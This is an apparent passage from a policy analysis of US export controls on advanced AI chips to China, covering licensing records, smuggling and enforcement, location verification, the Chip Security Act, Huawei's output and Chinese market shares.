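Other conditions bar military users and companies on the Entity List from receiving the chips or using them remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and several other countries. Unless BIS agrees, the buyer may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips (the internal numbers that training produces) with anyone not named in the application. American officials would struggle to check compliance with these conditions once the chips are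 in China. The testing requirement is easier to enforce because it applies before export. An independent American laboratory must confirm each shipment's specifications, though it may do so by testing a sample of the chips.

The 25% charge is not in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule. Trump announced it on social media, and the government introduced a tariff on chips of the same performance level alongside the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The easier review applies only to chips tested in the United States and exported from there, so a chip made in Taiwan must first enter the country, where customs officers can charge the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips as imports.

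Many in Congress disliked the new policy. Within a week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would require licences by law for certain AI chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

### What the licensing records show

On 19 November 2026 the same committee published the government's normally confidential records of these licences. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) gives the cut-off date as 11 May and counts 21 applications.

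The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together nearly a third of the total. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies that it links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and asked whether BIS had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The approvals may not have broken the January rule, because the export rules define a "military end user" separately from the Pentagon's list. But they are odd given that BIS originally justified the control partly by China's military use of computing.

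Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, also said that two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, were fronts for smugglers. Freedom Bunker reports that New York Times journalists found empty offices at both companies' addresses. It isn't clear whether BIS approved any sales through them. If it did, some licensed chips could have gone to buyers BIS never reviewed.

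The government approved far more chips than Nvidia delivered. In February a Commerce Department official testified that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten Chinese companies had clearance, but none had received any chips. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*. Large orders for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are marked "not shipped" in the committee's records, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Nvidia now says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD has not disclosed how many chips it delivered.

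If all the approved chips had been delivered, they would have added at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, counting an H200 as one and an MI325X as about 1.3. US licences would then have supplied more restricted computing power in half a year than smugglers had in several years, since Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. The small number of deliveries isn't a success for the controls, because the US government had agreed to the sales and Beijing was limiting H200 purchases for its own reasons.

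The 3.4 million figure also gives some idea of how many chips Chinese companies would buy if they could, a number missing from estimates of what the controls stop. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled by the end of 2025 is only about a fifth as large, which suggests that smugglers have met a fairly small part of the demand. The figure probably overstates real demand, because companies that expect officials to cut their requests have a reason to ask for too much. Some of the largest buyers also appear in both Nvidia's and AMD's applications, perhaps because they wanted two possible suppliers for the same data centres. But even if real demand was half of what the companies requested, it would still be about two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate.

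## What enforcement can and cannot stop

To stop smugglers, the US government would need to know roughly where exported chips are, check on the companies that claim to have them, get help from the countries the chips pass through, and impose penalties that outweigh the smugglers' profits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls depend on abilities like these but don't provide them.

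The government has not yet seriously attempted all four. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after export.

### BIS's budget, inspectors and fines

BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in the 2026 fiscal year. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress for $301 million and 669 positions for the following year. According to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, the whole agency had $235 million and requested $450 million. BIS uses this money to police every civilian product with military uses that the United States controls, and AI chips are a small part of those products. By comparison, CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases.

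Kessler told Congress that his staff have more cases and leads than they can handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". As an agency head asking for money, he has a reason to say this, but the inspection record also suggests that the unit is too small.

BIS relies on end-use checks, in which an officer verifies that a foreign buyer is genuine and is using the goods as declared. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026), a proposal to expand the programme, puts the number of export control officers abroad at 11 in 2025. The officers carried out over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, which would be nearly 130 each if there were also 11 of them then. Kessler said there were 25 "enforcement officials" overseas and wants to raise that number to 65. BIS may have hired more people since 2025, or Kessler may have counted other staff.

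Commerce OIG (2026), a report by the Commerce Department's inspector general, found that after arrival, officers check less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. For checks related to Russia and Belarus, the audit also found that BIS had no detailed procedures and that staff did not always open an investigation after an unfavourable check. BIS could fix both failures without hiring anyone.

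The maximum fine for breaking the export rules is twice the value of the illegal sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told Congress that this is too low to deter violators (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). For large deals, though, the size of the fine doesn't seem to be the main problem. A smuggler who buys servers for $10 million and sells them for $15 million faces a maximum fine of $30 million, six times his profit, so he would lose money on average if he had to pay it more than one time in six. But a shell company may have no assets to seize, and its owner may live somewhere that won't extradite him. Catching more smugglers would probably deter them better than raising a fine that few of them pay.

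Established companies do pay penalties. Kessler said that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, has since agreed to pay $252 million. But none of the large settlements Kessler listed was about AI chips. For AI chips, he cited the Super Micro indictment.

CNAS suggests some cheaper ways to find smugglers. Congress could pay whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines, as US financial regulators already do, and BIS could require companies to notify it whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands. Whistleblowers seem especially promising because a warehouse worker may see someone moving serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, which an inspector who visits once could miss.

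### Why a leaky control works like a tax

Even if every smuggled chip got through, the controls could still reduce the number China obtains, because smugglers charge more than Nvidia does. Lee and Li's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* cites Financial Times reporting from July 2025 that Chinese dealers were selling servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips for about $420,000 to $490,000. That was about 50% above the normal price.

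Suppose the normal price is $300,000 and a Chinese company has $90 million to spend. It could buy 300 servers legally. At the smuggler's price of $450,000 it can buy only 200, or two-thirds as many, and $30 million of its money goes to smugglers. In general,

share of chips a fixed budget still buys = 1 ÷ (1 + markup)

| Markup | Share of chips still bought |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
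| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% |

If the markup fell to zero and buyers could get as many chips as they wanted, the controls would no longer reduce China's computing power.

The two-thirds figure depends on the company's budget being fixed. A rich company might pay $135 million for all 300 servers, in which case the control raises its spending without reducing the number of chips it gets. The markup also applies only to the servers, while a data centre also needs buildings and electricity. If servers normally account for 60% of the total cost, a 50% markup raises the total by 30%, and the same budget buys about 77% as much.

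Other costs make smuggled chips a worse deal than their price suggests. Nvidia says that it supports only authorised products, so buyers depend on local dealers, some of whom offer testing and repairs. Deliveries can also be late or never arrive. Suppose faults keep 10% of the servers idle, and the servers arrive six months late when they would have been useful for four years. The company in the example then gets

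0.67 × 0.9 × 0.875 ≈ 0.53

or about half the computing power it could have bought legally. The fault and delay figures are made up for illustration, but they show that modest problems add up.

The markup may be a better measure of enforcement than the number of smuggled chips. Stricter enforcement makes smuggling riskier, so smugglers should charge more, whereas the number of chips also rises when demand grows. But the 50% figure comes from a few months in 2025, just after Washington cut off sales of the H20, and prices may have changed a lot since then. The Financial Times also reported in September 2024, in an article cited by CNAS, that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Half-empty data centres could explain the low rents, but such rents still make it harder to believe that Chinese users have always paid a large premium.

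### How location verification works

Location verification would help with the problem Burga describes. In the version that most researchers favour, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with a signature that only that chip can make. The server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), and the signal has to go there and back. Therefore

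greatest possible distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the server is in Singapore and a chip that should be in Malaysia replies within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 750 km from the server. China's nearest province is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China.

If a chip's reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip is at most 4,500 km from the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS smuggling estimate, as saying that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". Within that distance, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Malaysia on a slow network. A slow reply therefore can't prove that a chip is inside China, though a fast one can prove that it's outside.

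Smugglers can delay a chip's reply, but they can't make it travel faster than light. This makes the method harder to spoof than GPS, whose signals are easy to fake and don't get through data centre walls. Dummy servers with genuine stickers, like those in the Super Micro case, would also fail because they can't produce the chip's signature. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the secret key from the chip and put it in a machine near the checking server.

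*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the checking servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) notes that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

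The easiest way to evade the check is to stop the chip from replying. A chip might also stop replying because it has broken or the network is down, so an inspector still has to go and look. CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. Leads would still be valuable to BIS because it makes so few visits. If 2,000 chips in one data centre stopped replying on the same day, BIS would know where to send an officer and which company had to account for them.

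### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, argued in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports mandatory tracking, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own tracking software, which makes the association's claim hard to accept.

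Nvidia has also objected to "backdoors" and "kill switches", meaning hidden ways for outsiders to get into a chip or turn it off. A location check needs neither. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the proposed law forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only establishes that the law does not require them. Foreign customers might reasonably worry that Washington would later ask for more than a location check.

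A more serious objection to location checks is that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore can't detect Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

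Nvidia's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, began as a tool for managing data centres. The owner of the chips installs a program that reports temperatures, faults and power use but can't change anything on the machine. Nvidia says in its introduction to the software that a daily check uses a signature from each chip to confirm that the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with it. The check works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200.

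Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the tracking software estimates a chip's location from network delays and data from the chip, but that Nvidia does not automatically receive the location from every customer.

The software was voluntary at first, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that anyone could decline it. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia will use the software to verify the identity and location of chips when BIS inspects a site, and will also carry out its own physical inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

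That is a real change, since a company like Megaspeed would presumably have to join. But the software covers only a little over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse, and the requirement may miss shell companies that buy small batches from resellers. Nvidia could also drop the requirement once Congress loses interest, which is one reason to put it into law.

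### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, in a version that would also require chipmakers to report credible evidence of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

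Under the March text, Commerce could choose regular audits instead of a location check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so owners could hide the evidence before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case supports the point, since the defendants allegedly had time to fill a warehouse with dummies. If Commerce chose audits that owners could anticipate, the law might add little to the checks BIS already makes.

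The bill is close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of that report it had not released the final text of this one or voted on it. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, compulsory checks might not start until the end of 2027. They would not affect chips that smugglers have already delivered.

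Another bill in the same package, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS could then no longer allow those sales on its own, so full repeal would need a vote in Congress.

### Smuggling routes and use inside China

CNAS supports stronger enforcement, arguing that smuggling has flourished partly because BIS is short of money and nobody has tried the obvious remedies. This seems mostly right for the countries that chips pass through on their way to China. Smugglers in the known cases used shell companies, false paperwork and repacked boxes, which investigators know how to detect when they have the time. Some smugglers would still get through, but each extra risk should raise the price they charge.

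Enforcement has lacked political will as well as money. Eastland recalls that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully against a bill that would have given American companies first claim on AI chips. The mood has since changed. At Huang's hearing, Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Whether Congress gives BIS the money it asked for will be a better test of the will to enforce than speeches are.

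Washington also can't decide how hard other governments try to enforce the controls. An American officer has no police powers in Malaysia. Singapore investigated Megaspeed but didn't find enough evidence to charge the executive it questioned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* acknowledges that some partners' controls still don't match American ones, especially on chipmaking equipment. The United States has some leverage, because these countries want to keep buying the chips.

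More money would achieve much less inside China, because American officers can't search a Chinese data centre without Beijing's permission. Location checks would only confirm that a licensed H200 was in China, where it's allowed to be. They wouldn't show whether the buyer was keeping to the conditions of the licence.

A flat ban on chips in China is easier to enforce than a licence that lets them in on conditions. Under a ban, any restricted chip found in Shenzhen is evidence that someone broke the rules. Once BIS has licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s, an investigator who finds one there has to trace its serial number to learn whether anyone did.

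## Whether controls speed up China's own chipmaking

Better enforcement would keep more Nvidia chips out of China, but it would also give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Some critics think this makes the controls self-defeating, because money that would have gone to Nvidia instead funds the development of better Chinese chips.

### The case that controls help Huawei

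Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, would benefit most. When Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they order from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better designs and more production. Its new customers also find faults in its software and rewrite their own programs to work with it, so Nvidia has a harder time winning them back. Eventually Huawei may have enough good chips to sell abroad, and countries that would have relied on American technology would rely on China's instead.

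Huang told House members in December 2026 that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to written remarks quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*. He also argues that Chinese companies will come to depend on American technology if they can buy it. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs a financial research firm, compared this strategy to a drug dealer's.

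Nvidia would earn billions of dollars from these sales, so Huang has a strong reason to believe they are good for America. He also has a reason to exaggerate how close China is. In November 2025 he said that China was "going to win the AI race", then revised this to say it was nanoseconds behind (FDD, 2026).

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that the US market is too small to pay for each new generation of chips, so an American company that loses China will have less to spend on research. ITIF's main evidence that controls help China is Huawei's history. In 2019 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910. After US restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China and released the 910B in 2022, then the 910C in 2025. ITIF reported that analysts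 expected the 910C to match the H100 at 60–70% of the cost.

This example is weaker than it looks, because TSMC went on making Huawei's chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes how Huawei apparently used shell companies to order them. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the processors) in 2023 and 2024. So some of what ITIF treats as Chinese substitution was evasion of the controls. The 910C also performs only about 60% as well as an H100, according to researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, so at 60–70% of the cost, a buyer would save little or nothing for the same performance.

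### Whether China would have done it anyway

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing had decided to replace foreign chips long before 2022. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) points to the national chip fund that China set up in 2014 and to "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan published in 2015.

China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls, but the controls may still have changed its pace. ITIF lists three rounds of state investment: 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in 2024. The 2024 round was nearly 70% larger than the 2019 round, which could be a response to the controls. But the 2019 round was itself almost 50% larger than the 2014 round, so funding was already rising.

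Customers seem to have changed their behaviour more than the government did. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Years of official encouragement hadn't persuaded Chinese companies to give up Nvidia. Now Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026 because of orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run well on Huawei's chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to it. This change in customers' behaviour is probably the best evidence for Huang's argument.

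However, Huawei can't make enough chips to meet existing demand, so more customers raise its prices before they raise its output. The price of its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, has reportedly risen by about 20%. If the controls alone had raised the prices of all Huawei's AI chips by that much, the increase would account for about $2 billion of its $12 billion in AI chip revenue. That would help Huawei, but China's latest chip fund is more than 20 times that amount. The controls may matter more by assuring Huawei of buyers for several years, which makes a new factory a safer investment.

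Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips", as quoted in The Korea Times. He argues that China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, but that this will take many years, and American chips would make up its shortfall in the meantime. Amodei has a commercial interest too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need those chips.

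### What limits Chinese output

A chip factory uses light to print patterns on a silicon wafer, and finer patterns let it fit more transistors into the same space. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which China cannot buy. Chinese factories use older machines that must expose the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce mistakes.

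The yield, or share of dies that work, is therefore low. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, gets yields below 50% with its 7-nanometre process, compared with 90% at TSMC. If a wafer has room for 60 dies, TSMC would get 54 good ones, while SMIC, at a yield of 45%, would get 27. SMIC would need twice as many wafers, and twice as much time on its scarce machines, to produce the same number. The Asia Society cites estimates that in the more advanced 5-nanometre class, SMIC's yields are about a third of TSMC's and its process costs 40–50% more.

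A working die also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States stopped selling to China in December 2024. McGuire reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000–300,000 chips because it lacked memory. But the market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei may have had more memory in stock than SemiAnalysis thought, or IDC may have included weaker chips.

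China is also short of capacity for advanced packaging, the process that joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Huawei's software makes its chips harder to use. Developers complain that its programming tools crash and are poorly documented, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to help large customers move their code from Nvidia's tools.

Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that production capacity would be the main constraint through 2028 but should ease considerably within about five years. Analysts cited in the same report think China needs at least ten years to match today's EUV machines.

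### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

McGuire projected how much computing power Huawei would produce each year as a share of Nvidia's:

share = (Huawei chips × performance per chip) ÷ (Nvidia chips × performance per chip)

He took the performance figures from the two companies' published plans and made two sets of assumptions about Huawei's production. For the median case, he used the high end of public estimates for 2025 and assumed that output would keep growing. For the aggressive case, he doubled those numbers.

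| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's share of computing power, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027.

In the aggressive case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, while Nvidia's output slightly more than doubles. Huawei's share can still fall only if the average Nvidia chip improves about five times as much as the average Huawei chip. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times by late 2027, partly because Huawei planned to release chips in 2026 with a lower TPP than the 910C. His forecast therefore depends heavily on Nvidia delivering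 its planned chips on time.

McGuire's median case already looks too low. IDC's count of 812,000 chips for 2025 almost exactly matches his aggressive case. For 2026, the Wall Street Journal's sources expect Huawei to ship about 1.5 million, halfway between his two assumptions. They expect about half of those to be from the 950 series, as he assumed. If his other numbers are right, Huawei will produce about 3% of Nvidia's computing power this year. That is about 50% more than the median case implies, but still very little.

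Other estimates are harder to compare. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects Chinese vendors together to ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 136% from 2025 and about 13% of the world market. That implies about 900,000 chips in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million. DIGITIMES presumably leaves out weaker chips that IDC includes, so IDC's total may make Huawei's output look stronger than it was.

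Huawei's share is small, but it might have been even smaller without the controls, so it doesn't refute Huang. It supports Amodei's argument more directly. Huawei's entire 2026 output of 1.5 million chips equals about 900,000 H100s if each chip does 60% of an H100's work. The H200-class chips that BIS licensed for China in about half a year would have supplied nearly as much computing power. McGuire calculated that sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power that year than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029.

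### Market shares in China

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market, according to Blablová and Rahman. Two Reuters reports give IDC's data for later years: *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, published in Khaleej Times, and Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
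| Nvidia | 55% (2.2 million chips) | 34% (678,000) |
| Huawei | 20% (812,000) | 28% (572,000) |
| All Chinese vendors | 41% (1.65 million) | at least 47% |

Huang described a much worse collapse in October 2025, when he said that Nvidia had gone from 95% of the Chinese market to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. IDC didn't say which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled chips, so Huang may have meant something narrower. But his figure is hard to reconcile with more than two million Nvidia chips shipped that year.

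Chinese suppliers have replaced most of the chips that Nvidia no longer sells, at least by number. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier. Shipments of AI chips other than GPUs, which come almost entirely from Huawei and three other Chinese companies, rose by about 450,000.

Chip counts can be misleading, though, because Nvidia's legal exports include some very weak chips. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, and one Ascend 910C can do roughly as much computing as four H20s. Huawei may already supply more computing power in China than Nvidia does if Nvidia mostly shipped chips like the H20, but Nvidia is probably still ahead if IDC's total includes many smuggled Blackwells.

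These data also can't separate the effects of American and Chinese policy on the shift. Washington limited what Nvidia could sell, while Beijing promoted Chinese chips and made companies seek approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allowed.

### What Nvidia has lost

Nvidia's sales to China rose for the first two years of the controls. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* gives these figures, which include Hong Kong:

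| Year | Sales to China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2022 | $5.8 billion | 21.5% |
| 2023 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2024 | $17.1 billion | 13% |
| 2025 (nine months) | $11.3 billion | 7.6% |

Nvidia earned more than twice as much from China in 2024 as in 2021, but China's share of its revenue halved because sales elsewhere grew much faster. If China had accounted for 26% of revenue in 2024, as in 2021, Nvidia would have sold about $40 billion there, or $23 billion more than it did. That difference probably overstates its loss, because Nvidia could barely make enough chips for American customers and so could sell many of the chips it kept out of China elsewhere.

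ITIF's worry about research spending doesn't seem to fit Nvidia. Nvidia's sales outside China grew more than fivefold between 2021 and 2024, which should pay for much research. The $5.5 billion loss that ITIF cites from the April 2025 restrictions on the H20 was small compared with Nvidia's revenue of nearly $150 billion in the first nine months of that year. ITIF's argument would be stronger if demand outside China fell, or for a supplier that depends more on Chinese customers.

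### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia chips

Huang's strategy works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies become dependent on Nvidia. Washington has reopened sales twice since 2025, and Beijing restricted those sales both times.

In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying it, citing security concerns, and about 700,000 chips sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter.

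Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, seems to have made China less willing to buy American chips by saying publicly that selling it Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Chinese leaders found this insulting, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying the chips. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, reportedly warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor.

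When Trump approved the much stronger H200 in December 2025, Chinese officials considered requiring companies to buy a set number of domestic chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). By July 2026 they had reportedly decided to allow limited purchases for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and wanted companies to run the finished models on Chinese chips. Beijing's limit was tighter than that of BIS, which had licensed more than four times as many chips.

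In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because China had not approved their import, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The asking price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), a clear sign that Chinese companies wanted more. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended in October, before it stopped shipping them.

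McGuire thinks Beijing refused the H20 to bargain for better chips. That was plausible in December 2025, just after Washington had offered the H200. It is less convincing now that Beijing has limited the H200 too, though Beijing could be holding out for Blackwell. *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that Huang gave a similar explanation, telling reporters that China wouldn't accept degraded chips. If either explanation is right, Beijing might buy more if repeal made Nvidia's best chips available. Nobody can rule this out, because Washington hasn't allowed those sales since the controls began.

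Still, repeal would probably restore less revenue and less Chinese dependence on American chips than Huang expects. Beijing's reported instructions would let companies use Nvidia chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but require them to run models on chips from Huawei and its Chinese competitors. China could then get the computing power it lacks while Huawei kept its customers. FDD similarly predicts that Beijing will take whatever Washington offers and continue replacing American suppliers.

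Beijing's limits also weaken one argument against repeal. If China won't let in many American chips, lifting the controls would add less to its computing power than McGuire fears. Nvidia can also earn money in China without repeal. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that the rules already allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion, though it isn't clear how many Beijing will let in.

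### How chip controls and equipment controls interact

Chip controls increase the demand for Chinese chips, while equipment controls limit the supply. If China can't get the machines it needs, Huawei's extra customers mostly have to wait or pay more. If it can get them, by smuggling or by building its own, those customers' spending helps Chinese factories expand. The argument that chip controls speed up China's own chipmaking is therefore strongest if equipment controls are weak. The ban on chips also makes chipmaking machines more valuable to China, which gives Chinese companies more reason to evade the equipment controls.

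ITIF would ease the chip controls and keep the equipment controls, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." This is close to repeal as defined here. ITIF's reasoning could also count against the equipment controls, since a ban on foreign machines reserves the Chinese market for Chinese toolmakers. ITIF accepts that China may eventually get around some of these controls but expects them to hold in the near term. That expectation seems reasonable if China needs ten years or more to match today's EUV machines.

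But a finished Nvidia chip gives China much of what the equipment controls are meant to deny it. Each H200 is made in a TSMC factory that SMIC can't match, and contains a type of high-bandwidth memory that US rules forbid anyone to sell to China separately. Under ITIF's policy, Chinese developers would get this computing power immediately. In return, the US would see Huawei lose customers over the following years, unless Beijing protected it by limiting imports again.

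## How much the controls hold back Chinese AI

Chinese developers can use perhaps an eighth of the world's AI computing power, yet their best models trail the best American ones by only about half a year. Supporters of the controls usually cite the share of computing power, while opponents cite the short lag between models. Both figures can be right, because AI improves so quickly that a developer with a small fraction of its rival's chips may be only months behind.

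### China's share of the world's computing power

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI calculated these shares from customs records and Chinese production data. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, shows the American share of new computing power rising from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026.

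China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with smuggling, so the 10% probably includes some, but not all, of the smuggled chips.

Counting chips by owner gives a lower figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides each chipmaker's sales among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and evidence about data centres. By this method, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. The 5% leaves out smuggled and rented chips, so it understates how much computing power Chinese developers can use.

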